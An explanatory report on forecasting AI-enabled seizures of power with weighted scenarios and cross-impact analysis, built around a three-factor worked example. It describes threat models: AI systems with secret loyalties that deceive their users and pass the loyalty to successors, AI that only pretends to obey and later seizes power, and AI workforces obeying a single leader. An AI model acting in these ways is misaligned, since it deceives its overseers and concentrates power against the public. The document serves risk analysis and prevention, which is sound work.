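# Probability-weighted scenarios and cross-impact analysis for AI-enabled power concentration

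## What a weighted scenario set is and why this risk calls for one

A weighted scenario set is a list of possible futures, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. To build one, an analyst picks a few uncertain factors that bear on some event, lists the ways each could turn out, and judges how likely each combination is. The method suits events that are very rare or have never happened. There are few or no past cases to count, so the analyst reasons from the conditions that would bring the event about.

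In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group uses advanced AI to take or keep control of a state outside lawful limits. No group has done this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that three conditions would each make it more likely: AI workers that obey only an institution's leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems for a few people. The conditions also reinforce one another. A company head whose AI workers obey only him could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, and no human engineer would be in a position to object. Forethought concludes that these interactions make the risk higher than it would be if the conditions were independent.

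A single figure given on instinct hides the reasoning behind it. If one forecaster says two per cent and another says ten, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the technology, the politics, or how one affects the other. Guessing the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the guesses shows more of the reasoning, but it treats the conditions as unrelated, which Forethought denies. A weighted scenario set shows the separate judgements and lets the forecaster state how the conditions depend on each other.

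### How a seizure differs from a coup, a self-coup and a slow drift

Political scientists have names for several ways of taking power unlawfully, but none fits the AI case exactly. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) give the standard definition of a coup attempt: an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

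Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled seizure of power, but only the military officials fit that definition comfortably. Powell and Thyne leave out power grabs by the sitting leader, because the leader cannot be both perpetrator and target. They also require the perpetrators to come from within the state, so they would not count one of Forethought's illustrative stories as a coup. In that story, the government tries to break up an AI company, and its chief executive orders his robot workforce to build an army of small drones and declares himself acting head of state.

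A sitting leader's override of the constitution is usually called a self-coup, or *autogolpe*. In Asia Times, political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain a dataset of coups, describe self-coups as coups in reverse, in which the leader acts illegally against the courts, the parliament or an election result to stay longer or gain more power. Their example is South Korea, which had been a democracy for decades when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The decree lasted about six hours. In February 2026, Koo reported in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection in Martial Law Trial* that a Seoul court had convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection. Yoon maintains that the decree was a lawful use of presidential power, and a ruling on his appeal is due on January 26, 2027, according to UA.News'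 *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a leader has acted "outside lawful limits", and after a successful seizure the courts may no longer be free to do so.

Illegality also separates a self-coup from a power grab by permitted means. Chin and Wright accept that extending presidential term limits may damage democracy, but they do not count Evo Morales's 2017 extension in Bolivia as a self-coup because the legislature and the courts went along with it.

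Leaders can also gather power in small steps. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, distinguishes self-coups, which are rapid, from incumbent takeovers, in which the leader gains power through incremental and half-legal measures. He acknowledges that the two overlap and that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. *Incumbent takeovers*, an article that introduces a dataset of the slower kind, gives Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary as a recent case. An AI-enabled version might look like another of Forethought's stories, in which a head of state with sole access to superhuman political strategy wins landslides and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, and finally dissolves the legislature. The last step is plainly a seizure of power, but reasonable people will differ on whether the seizure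 began earlier, so an analyst has to define when a seizure begins before assigning any numbers.

AI-enabled power concentration is broader than all of these. It is the outcome in which AI gives a few people unchecked power, whether by a seizure or gradually. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes two routes besides the power grab. Some actors could become so rich from automation that they bypass existing institutions, and most people could lose the ability to understand events well enough to coordinate in their own defence. Neither route requires anyone to break a law on a particular day. A seizure may be one step towards concentrated power, or the step that completes it, but a forecast that covers only seizures will miss the futures in which a few people end up in charge without one.

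In all these precedents, coup plotters and overreaching presidents needed other people, who could refuse. AI might remove that need. Chin and Wright attribute most failed self-coups to defections among military and party elites, but a fully automated force built to obey one person has no officers who can change sides. This is the main reason to doubt that the frequency of past coups carries over to this risk, and to examine the conditions as well as the historical record.

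### Factors, scenarios and three kinds of probability

A factor is an uncertain feature of the future that takes one of several listed outcomes. In a weighted set, a scenario is only a combination of these outcomes, one for each factor. A story about the future, which is what the word often means, can be added later.

Take a traveller who has a flight to catch tomorrow. Two factors matter to her: the weather, which will be rainy or dry, and the road to the airport, which will be jammed or clear. Two factors with two outcomes each make four scenarios. Suppose she gives them these probabilities, which are made up:

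| | Road jammed | Road clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Dry | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The four figures in the middle are joint probabilities, which give the probability that two outcomes both occur. The totals at the edges are marginal probabilities, the probability of one outcome regardless of the other factor. The marginal probability of rain is 0.30, and that of a jam is 0.19.

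A conditional probability is the probability of one outcome given that another occurs. It comes from dividing a joint probability by a marginal one:

P(jam | rain) = P(jam and rain) / P(rain) = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40

For a dry day, the same calculation gives 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10, so a jam is four times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. The probability of rain given a jam is 0.12 / 0.19, or about 0.63. People easily confuse this with the probability of a jam given rain, which is the 0.40 above.

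What the traveller wants to know is whether she will miss the flight. Say she has a 2% chance of missing it if the road is clear, in any weather. If the road is jammed on a dry day the chance is 20%, because she can get out and walk the last mile. If it is jammed in the rain, it is 50%. Her overall risk is the sum, over all scenarios, of the probability of the scenario times the probability of missing the flight in it:

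P(miss) = Σ P(scenario) × P(miss | scenario)

This comes to 0.060 + 0.014 + 0.0036 + 0.0126, or about 9%. If she had ignored the link between rain and jams and multiplied the marginal probabilities, she would have given the worst scenario a probability of 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.057, less than half its proper weight, and put her overall risk at about 7%.

The gap between 7% and 9% illustrates Forethought's point about interactions, but it requires both that rain makes jams more likely and that rain and a jam together raise her risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If rain added the same amount to her risk whether or not the road was jammed, the link between them would not change the total. Similarly, the tendency of conditions for an AI-enabled seizure to occur together increases the total risk only if their combined effect is also greater than the sum of their separate effects. Forethought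 gives qualitative reasons to believe both, but no measurements.

The traveller's four scenarios cover every listed possibility, and no two of them can both happen. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, build their method on sets with these two properties. They also show that such sets grow quickly, from 243 scenarios for five factors with three outcomes each to nearly ten million for ten factors with five outcomes each. Most policy and corporate studies develop only four to eight scenarios, which may do no harm when the aim is to get managers thinking. But in a risk assessment, Salo and colleagues warn, an analyst who uses only a handful may underestimate or neglect the risk in the scenarios left out, and so may judge a danger tolerable when it is not. Their own case is nuclear waste, where, as with AI-enabled power concentration,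 the events that matter are rare and data are scarce. For this risk too, it seems better to keep a few factors and weigh every combination than to list many factors and write up only the combinations that stand out.

### Three schools of scenario work

Weighting of this kind belongs to one of several traditions. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario methods into three main schools. The first, intuitive logics, became well known through the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s. Its practitioners write descriptive stories about possible futures, usually without numbers, to challenge decision-makers' assumptions. Practitioners of the second, probabilistic modified trends, put figures on expert judgement, for instance by estimating how far an event would push a trend off its historical path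 or how one event would change the chances of another. The third, the French school, combines structured analytical tools with the storytelling of the first. It is called *la prospective*, after a term the philosopher Gaston Berger introduced in the 1950s.

Much of the writing on AI-enabled seizures of power resembles the first school's. Forethought describes a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, head of a centralised government AI project, who plants a hidden loyalty in every system the project builds and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots. 80,000 Hours follows a fictional company called Apex AI from a research breakthrough in 2029 to quiet control of national policy in 2035, and warns that its story is very stylised and that events could go many other ways. Such stories show a mechanism from start to finish, and a reader can draw candidate factors from them, such as whether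 the government centralises AI development or whether the army fields autonomous weapons. They don't help the reader judge how likely any of it is. Practitioners dispute whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs some view of likelihood, and will rely on an implicit one if nobody states it.

### The order of work

An analyst who wants a weighted set for this risk goes through eight steps.

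1. **Define the outcome.** The definition should let two people who disagree about everything else agree, when the period is over, on whether a seizure took place.
2. **Choose the factors.** Each needs a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur.
3. **Weight them.** Every outcome gets a marginal probability.
4. **Judge the dependence between them.** A cross-impact matrix, a table that states for each pair of outcomes how one bears on the other, holds these judgements. Together with the marginals they constrain the probability of each scenario.
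5. **Link the scenarios to the outcome.** For each scenario the analyst estimates how likely a seizure would be, often with a conditional tree, which breaks the event into a sequence of steps and gives each a probability given the steps before it. The sum in the traveller's example then yields an overall figure.
6. **Test for errors.** Some are arithmetical: the stated probabilities may be impossible to satisfy all at once. Others are psychological, as when a vivid story makes a scenario feel likelier than it is.
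7. **Fit the result to history.** Past coups and self-coups are imperfect relatives of this event, but a forecast far above or below their frequency needs a reason.
8. **Update.** Some observable events will settle sooner than the outcome does, and the weights should move when they do.

When a test at step 6 fails, the analyst usually goes back to steps 3 and 4. Salo and colleagues point out that experts who judge many pairs of outcomes without guidance can easily contradict themselves, and that it is then hard to tell which earlier judgement was wrong.

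One example illustrates the arithmetic in all eight. It has three factors, a ten-year horizon and a single unnamed established democracy, and is small enough to check with a pocket calculator. Its numbers are invented to show how the calculations work and are not estimates of the risk in any country. An established democracy is the harder test because coups almost never happen in such countries, as 80,000 Hours notes. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to do the same. A forecaster who looked only at the record would put the risk close to zero and could not say how much to change that estimate if machines replaced the soldiers.

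## Defining the outcome and choosing the factors

### An outcome that two judges would settle alike

A forecast of a seizure of power is worth little if, ten years on, two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether one took place. For the example country, a usable definition might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, a group of at most fifty people takes or keeps control of the national government by unlawful means. AI systems do a substantial part of the work. The group then holds control for at least ninety days.

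The figures of fifty people and ninety days are invented, like every number in the example. Another analyst may prefer different figures, but she has to choose a value for each.

The limit on the number of people excludes popular revolutions and takeovers by mass parties. The definition includes sitting leaders and company heads, whom Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes. It also includes foreign groups. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant hidden loyalties in another country's AI, so an analyst who wants to exclude conquest from abroad needs to say so. The definition omits motive because judges can't see it. Forethought also thinks whoever seizes power will most plausibly have started out wanting much less of it.

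Powell and Thyne's threshold of seven days would count a junta that collapses in its second week. A ninety-day threshold excludes such cases, but it also excludes a dictatorship that lasts two months. President Yoon's six-hour decree meets neither threshold, so it counts as an attempt, which an analyst can forecast separately. The seizure has to begin by the final date, but the ninety days can end after it. Otherwise a group that took power in December 2036 would never count.

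Judges can decide whether AI did a "substantial part" of the work by checking whether AI systems did jobs in the seizure that soldiers, police or officials did in 2026. This is easier to settle than whether the group could have succeeded without AI. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law to avoid breaking it, so the judges should define "lawful limits" by the constitution as it stood at the start of the period, plus any amendments that legislators passed without being threatened. The country's own courts may not be free to rule, so the analyst should name the judges in advance and pick some from abroad.

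Gradual cases are the hardest to classify. 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political", and includes any case in which a small group has consolidated ultimate control over the government. This definition covers gradual cases, but people applying it may disagree about when control became ultimate. A stricter rule names a triggering act. In the example, a seizure begins on the day the group first overrides a final court ruling, an election result or the legislature, and it counts if nobody reverses the override within ninety days. In Forethought's story of a head of state who wins landslides with superhuman advice, the seizure would date from the day he dissolves the legislature, unless he had already defied a court.

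This rule misses leaders who fill the courts with friends, because they never have to defy a court. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) accepted a similar limitation in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. For their library of AI crises that governments should prepare for, they chose cases with a clear trigger or tangible harm where possible, because these show when a crisis begins. A forecaster who does the same should track gradual concentration as a second outcome so that it isn't overlooked.

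An analyst can test a definition before using it by writing a dozen short invented cases, some of them hard to classify, and having two people classify each one independently. If they disagree about a case, the definition needs another clause. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a similar check for experts who rate government capabilities, in which several experts rate some of the same cases and their agreement shows how far to trust the ratings.

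### What a wider definition takes in and leaves out

80,000 Hours is concerned with an outcome in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Its definition differs from a coup-only one in both directions, as some cases show:

| Case | Coup only (Powell and Thyne) | The example's definition | Extreme power concentration (80,000 Hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use military robots to remove the president and rule for a year | In | In | Not by itself |
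| The head of an AI company does the same | Out | In | Not by itself |
| A president ignores an election defeat, and automated police keep him in office | Out | In | Not by itself |
| A president with superhuman advice wins every election and breaks no law | Out | Out | In, if few people end up deciding everything important |
| An AI company comes to own most of the economy, and the government depends on it | Out | Out | In, on the same condition |
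| An AI system takes power for itself | Out | Out | Out |

The first three cases are not in the last column because, as 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Control of one state could still be far from control of the future. A power grab in the United States or China could lead to world dominance if that country also led in AI, while one in a mid-sized democracy would probably not change who makes most of the world's decisions.

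Some seizures of power don't count as extreme concentration, and some extreme concentration happens without a seizure, so neither probability sets a limit on the other. Readers therefore can't treat a figure for "AI power concentration" as an upper limit on the risk of a coup.

The last row is not clear-cut. 80,000 Hours covers only power held by humans but acknowledges that many futures would mix human and AI control. Forethought describes one such mixture, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to obey them, and the systems later take power for themselves. Under the example's definition, this counts as a seizure if the people hold control for ninety days before the systems take it.

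### The pathways

After defining the outcome, the analyst needs to identify what could cause it. Forethought's first pathway is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, one that obeys a single person or a small group. This danger can arise without anyone planning a coup. In Forethought's example, a military under pressure from a rival hurries to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Setting these priorities is hard because laws, norms, instructions and morality often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

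The second pathway is secret loyalty. An AI system appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, AI systems with hidden aims existed only in basic forms that were easy to discover. Forethought gives two reasons this might change. If AI takes over the work of developing AI, a secretly loyal system can pass its loyalty on to its successors unnoticed until the army uses one of them. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its systems. Forethought acknowledges that detection will improve too, and doesn't claim to know whether detection or concealment will prevail.

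Unlike the other two pathways, the third, exclusive access, doesn't require the government or the army to have adopted AI on a large scale. A few people can use far stronger systems than anyone else for strategy, persuasion, weapons research or cyber operations. Forethought expects access to narrow at two levels. Between projects, rising costs and government centralisation could reduce the number of competitors, and a project whose AI improves itself could get far ahead of the rest. Within a project, managers may restrict the strongest systems for safety while keeping their own access, and researchers lose theirs when AI does their jobs.

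In Forethought's account, these conditions lead either to a coup with automated military forces or to a more conventional, AI-assisted coup or slide into autocracy. Forethought sets aside a few other routes without judging how plausible they are. In one, an AI company outgrows the state and buys up most of the country's resources without violence or lawbreaking.

80,000 Hours considers a broader version of that route. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would rely less on taxes from its citizens' work and so have one less reason to look after them. Elections might continue but matter less. A country or company might also outgrow the rest of the world, but it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading. More speculatively, the leader in AI might be the first to claim resources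 in space.

80,000 Hours also describes an epistemic route, which works through what people know and believe. Companies may conceal what their systems can do, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers may favour the firms that made them, or those with the best systems may use them to win over individual legislators. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of its routes and doubts that it would be enough alone, but it could still weaken resistance to the others. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, so an analyst can't pick the leading one and ignore the rest.

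### From pathways to factors

Pathways can't serve as scenarios, because several can be open at once and one can create another. An AI system with a secret loyalty might help its master fully and do poor work for everyone else, which would also give him exclusive access to its full capabilities. An analyst who estimated the probability of each pathway and added them up would count such a future twice. To avoid this, the analyst can turn the pathways into questions, each with a list of possible answers, and define each scenario as a combination of answers.

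Exactly one answer on each list must come true. Suppose the question is who leads in AI, and the answers are "an American company", "a Chinese company" and "a government project". These overlap, since a company might run a government's project, and they leave gaps, since a British company might lead or nobody might. "One private project", "one government project" and "anything else" would work if the analyst has a rule for projects of mixed ownership. "Anything else" covers whatever nobody thought of. If it looks like the most probable answer, the list needs more work.

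A factor also needs an answer in every scenario. "Whom do the army's robots obey?" has no answer if the army has no robots. A factor also should not contain the outcome. "Do the security forces support the coup?" presupposes an attempt, so it belongs among the steps that lead from the background conditions to a seizure. A condition that is nearly certain, or that would hardly change the risk, should be left out because it doubles the number of scenarios while adding almost no information.

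That doubling is the reason to be strict. A factor with three outcomes triples the number, so eleven of them give

3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios.

An analyst who spent one minute on each scenario and worked forty hours a week would need about 74 weeks to review them all. A computer can do the multiplication, but people still have to judge how the factors affect one another. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, compared with three pairs for three factors, and each pair of three-outcome factors has nine combinations of outcomes to consider.

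### Three factors and eight scenarios

The example uses three factors, each with the answer yes or no.

- **Lead:** one project's AI is far ahead of all others.
- **Automated force:** AI does much of the work of the army and police.
- **Unchecked loyalty:** nobody outside a small group can verify whose orders the AI follows.

Lead covers the part of exclusive access that concerns competition between projects. Forethought argues that once AI does the research itself, a lead of a few months could amount to years of progress at recent rates. It therefore makes sense to measure the gap by what the systems can do, so the answer is yes if the leader's best system can do whole kinds of work that no rival's system can. A "no" covers very different situations, including two projects level with each other and far ahead of everyone else, and a world with twenty equal competitors.

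Forethought's first two pathways depend on key institutions having adopted AI, so Automated force is a separate factor. For illustration, the answer is "yes" if AI systems fill at least a third of the army and police roles that people held in 2026. This threshold may be too high, because a small automated unit in the capital might matter more than the average across the whole force. 80,000 Hours notes that sixty troops were enough to depose President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. However, Dahomey was not an established democracy, and a lower threshold would group very different countries under the same "yes".

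Unchecked loyalty covers secret loyalties, as well as singular ones where outsiders can't tell what the AI would do if its orders conflicted with the law. It applies to the strongest systems that the government and the leading projects use, so analysts can assess it even when the army has few machines. If everyone can verify that the police AI obeys only the president, the factor is a "no" even though the danger is clear. An analyst who considers this case likely should split the factor into three outcomes: openly loyal to one leader, impossible to verify, and anything else.

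Each factor counts as a yes if its condition holds at any time in the ten years, as long as that is before any seizure of power. Otherwise, if a ruler automated the police after taking power, an effect of the seizure would look like one of its causes. For simplicity, the example ignores the possibility that two conditions each hold for a while but never at the same time.

Three yes/no factors make eight scenarios:

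| | Lead | Automated force | Unchecked loyalty | What the combination means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One project dominates, machines do much of the security forces' work, and outsiders can't check whom the AI obeys |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | One project dominates and the forces are automated, but outsiders can check the AI |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | One project dominates and outsiders can't check the AI, but people still staff the forces |
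| 4 | Yes | No | No | One project dominates under outside scrutiny, and people still staff the forces |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No project dominates, and the forces use AI that outsiders can't check |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No project dominates, and the forces use AI that outsiders can check |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No project dominates and people staff the forces, but outsiders can't check the AI |
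| 8 | No | No | No | None of the three conditions holds |

A seizure of power is possible in all eight scenarios. In the fifth, a head of state might seize power without help from a dominant AI company. In the eighth, people could still attempt a conventional coup and use AI for some of the work.

The factors leave out a lot, including whether anyone wants to seize power (Forethought makes no claim about this) and how access is shared within a project. They also omit the economic and epistemic routes, because the example forecasts only a seizure. An analyst interested in the wider outcome might add one factor for the government's financial dependence on AI companies and another for the public's ability to find out what is going on. That would make 32 scenarios, which is still manageable.

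### How published AI scenario sets compare

Most published scenario sets focus on how fast AI improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scenarios typically distinguish a slow takeoff, with continuous and visible progress, from a fast one that outside observers cannot keep up with. The four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also concern how AI innovation might advance or slow. The example has no factor for pace, because the risk of a seizure of power depends more directly on who is ahead and what the machines are doing. But rapid progress could make both Lead and Automated force more likely, so this omitted factor is one reason to expect the two to occur together.

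One published set did use cross-impact analysis. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in the public and private sectors on the likelihood and impact of possible AI developments. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, summarise the resulting futures as four clusters:

- slow progress, with AI spread widely among protectionist and isolated nations;
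- moderate progress, with several centres of AI development and power passing from states to leading AI companies;
- moderate progress, with many systems of low capability spread across the economy;
- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country.

The second cluster resembles 80,000 Hours' economic route, and the fourth has something in common with Lead. But each cluster bundles several factors, and together they don't cover every possibility. For example, they leave out fast, centralised progress in a Western country, which is the setting of Forethought's central story. The study didn't need to cover every possibility to show how risks differ between types of future, but assigning probabilities that add up to one would require adding a residual category.

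For its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science defined five axes with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, including "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". Diversity is a good reason to show policymakers a scenario, but it is not a measure of likelihood, and the eight combinations that lost the vote may have been just as probable.

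The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. These allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations in principle, and the report describes five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". The office states that the five are not mutually exclusive and that their likelihood is outside its scope. It also leaves out any policy response by the British government, so that departments can test their policies against the scenarios. A forecaster can't leave out government responses, because what a government does about AI in its own army is part of what she is trying to predict.

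The example's Lead factor roughly corresponds to "distribution and model access" in that set, and its Automated force factor to "adoption", which includes how much autonomy people grant to AI. Unchecked loyalty fits less well. The nearest uncertainty is "security", which covers whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how well malicious actors will exploit it. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends would seem secure in the first sense, but in a seizure of power the owner's intentions may be the problem.

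The scenarios by Mengesha and colleagues are the closest in form to the example. They cover four classes of crisis, including power concentration, with eight scenarios per class, one for each combination of three yes/no axes. For power concentration, the axes are whether someone deliberately aims at the outcome, whether that actor has authority to use the AI in this way, and whether a human approves the decisive action. These axes describe a crisis already under way, which suits a team studying what a government would need to respond. They would come too late to be useful factors in a forecast, because an analyst who knew that someone without authority was deliberately using AI to concentrate power would already know most of the answer.

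The team chose not to weight its scenarios because weights would bring back the prediction problem that the method is meant to avoid. It concedes that leaving them out is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each kind of threat counts. It cites a set of fifteen American emergency-planning scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism, that produced a list of capabilities also weighted towards terrorism. Treating the eight scenarios in the example as equally likely, with a probability of one eighth each, would likewise carry hidden assumptions, namely that each condition has an even chance of arising and that none makes another more likely.

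## Setting a first probability for each factor

With no past cases to count, the analyst has to judge the marginal probability of each factor from how things stand now and how they might change over ten years. She starts by fixing a threshold that an outsider could check, such as the third of army and police roles in the definition of Automated force. Next she works out how far the world is from the threshold now, and occasionally finds that it has already crossed it. She then lists what would have to change by the horizon, and what might prevent it. Finally she gives a range and a central value for the probability.

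Each piece of evidence needs a direction and a strength. Evidence is strong if it would be much more likely in a world heading for "yes" than in one heading for "no". A press release about a new military contract is weak evidence for Automated force, because armies sign such contracts in both worlds. Evidence is also weaker for years further ahead. A close race between AI companies in 2026 is a good guide to 2027 but a poor one to 2035.

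The range is easy to misread. A yes/no factor will simply turn out one way or the other, so there is no true percentage for the range to surround. The range shows how far the figure would move if the analyst gave full weight to one set of arguments. The central value averages the views she takes seriously, each weighted by how much she believes it:

P(yes) = Σ weight of view × P(yes | view)

Each first probability has to cover every future, including those in which the other two conditions hold. An analyst who estimates the probability of Automated force by picturing only an otherwise ordinary world will leave out some of those futures.

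### Lead: a close race so far

The analyst needs a measure to track the gap between the leader's best system and its rivals' over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A lead of 14 points over the nearest rival, or one year's progress, could serve as a rough sign that a project is far ahead. That threshold is invented, and judges would still have to check what the systems can do.

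Today's gap is much smaller. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Both companies have since released successors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a separate index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On November 17, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* placed GPT-6.2 Astra between Fable 5.2 and Gemini, which had 60, so the three companies were within five points of each other.

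The top position also changes hands often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models up to June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, which overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in February 2024. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as a hundred days. This lowers the probability of Lead substantially for the next year or two, but only slightly for the 2030s.

The count also overstates turnover because it is based on models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Before this period, GPT-4 led for 352 days, so long leads are possible, although a model can stay first for a year without being a year ahead of its competitors.

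Leads in a single field can be larger. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6.2 Astra then beat Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on a different robotics test, run by Artificial Analysis. A large gap on one benchmark is weak evidence for Lead until it appears on several tests and persists.

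Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far ahead a leader can get for as long as their developers keep releasing them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists their average lag behind the best closed models as around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the May 2026 gap at 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so a threshold in months and one in points can give different answers.

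In cyber operations, which could help someone seize power, estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates four to seven, less than the six to ten it had measured internally. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. These estimates come from different tests and models, so they aren't enough to tell whether the gap is closing. They raise Lead only a little, because the leader's nearest rival is another closed developer.

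Developers have also restricted access to some of their strongest cyber systems. PYMNTS reports that only approved security customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Anthropic requires organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards. Restrictions like these widen the gap between insiders and everyone else, but they don't put either company ahead of the other. They are therefore better evidence for Forethought's concern about exclusive access than for the narrower Lead factor.

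Progress within one company can be fast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company's previous model scored 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and the previous model scored 30.3%. A rival one generation behind could therefore be well behind in developing such attacks, but OpenAI compared Astra with its own earlier model, so Astra's lead over competitors is unknown.

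The main reason to give Lead a probability well above zero is Forethought's argument that a lead could grow quickly once AI does the research. A developer's own figure for the share of its research done by AI is weak evidence that this has begun, because the developer decides what counts and may benefit from a high number. Stronger evidence would be one company's progress accelerating while its rivals' did not. The index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which lowers Lead's probability slightly. But the index has no natural unit, so growth in the abilities that matter could still be accelerating.

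Rising costs could also reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Investors are evidently willing to fund more than one frontier company, at least for now, but if competing takes sums like this, few new rivals will replace those that drop out.

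### Automated force: wide use but few replaced soldiers

Software that helps an officer write reports doesn't count towards the one-third threshold for Automated force if the officer keeps her job. Most of the evidence here comes from the United States. It applies to the unnamed democracy in the example only to the extent that the country buys the same systems and faces the same military pressure.

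American forces already use AI from the leading companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, writes that Claude ran in classified systems and reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. These reports raise the probability somewhat because they show that the military trusts AI with sensitive work, but they don't show machines replacing soldiers.

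Contracts partly determine how much human approval remains. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that emails released by a court show the two sides were fighting over these restrictions, not over access.

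Courts have ruled both for and against the government. In August, a federal court in California struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. According to Adevărul, the majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

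This ruling raises the probability of Automated force, because it makes refusal harder for any company that sells to the military. OpenAI's agreement lowers it, because even the company that reached a deal describes limits on letting machines act alone. OpenAI says its terms forbid mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*, a Bulgarian news report.

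Neither effect should be large over ten years. The parties can renegotiate a contract several times in that period, and a government that dislikes a supplier's terms could adapt an open-weight model that is a few months behind. The dispute shows that senior officials want the freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't show that they plan to replace a third of the force.

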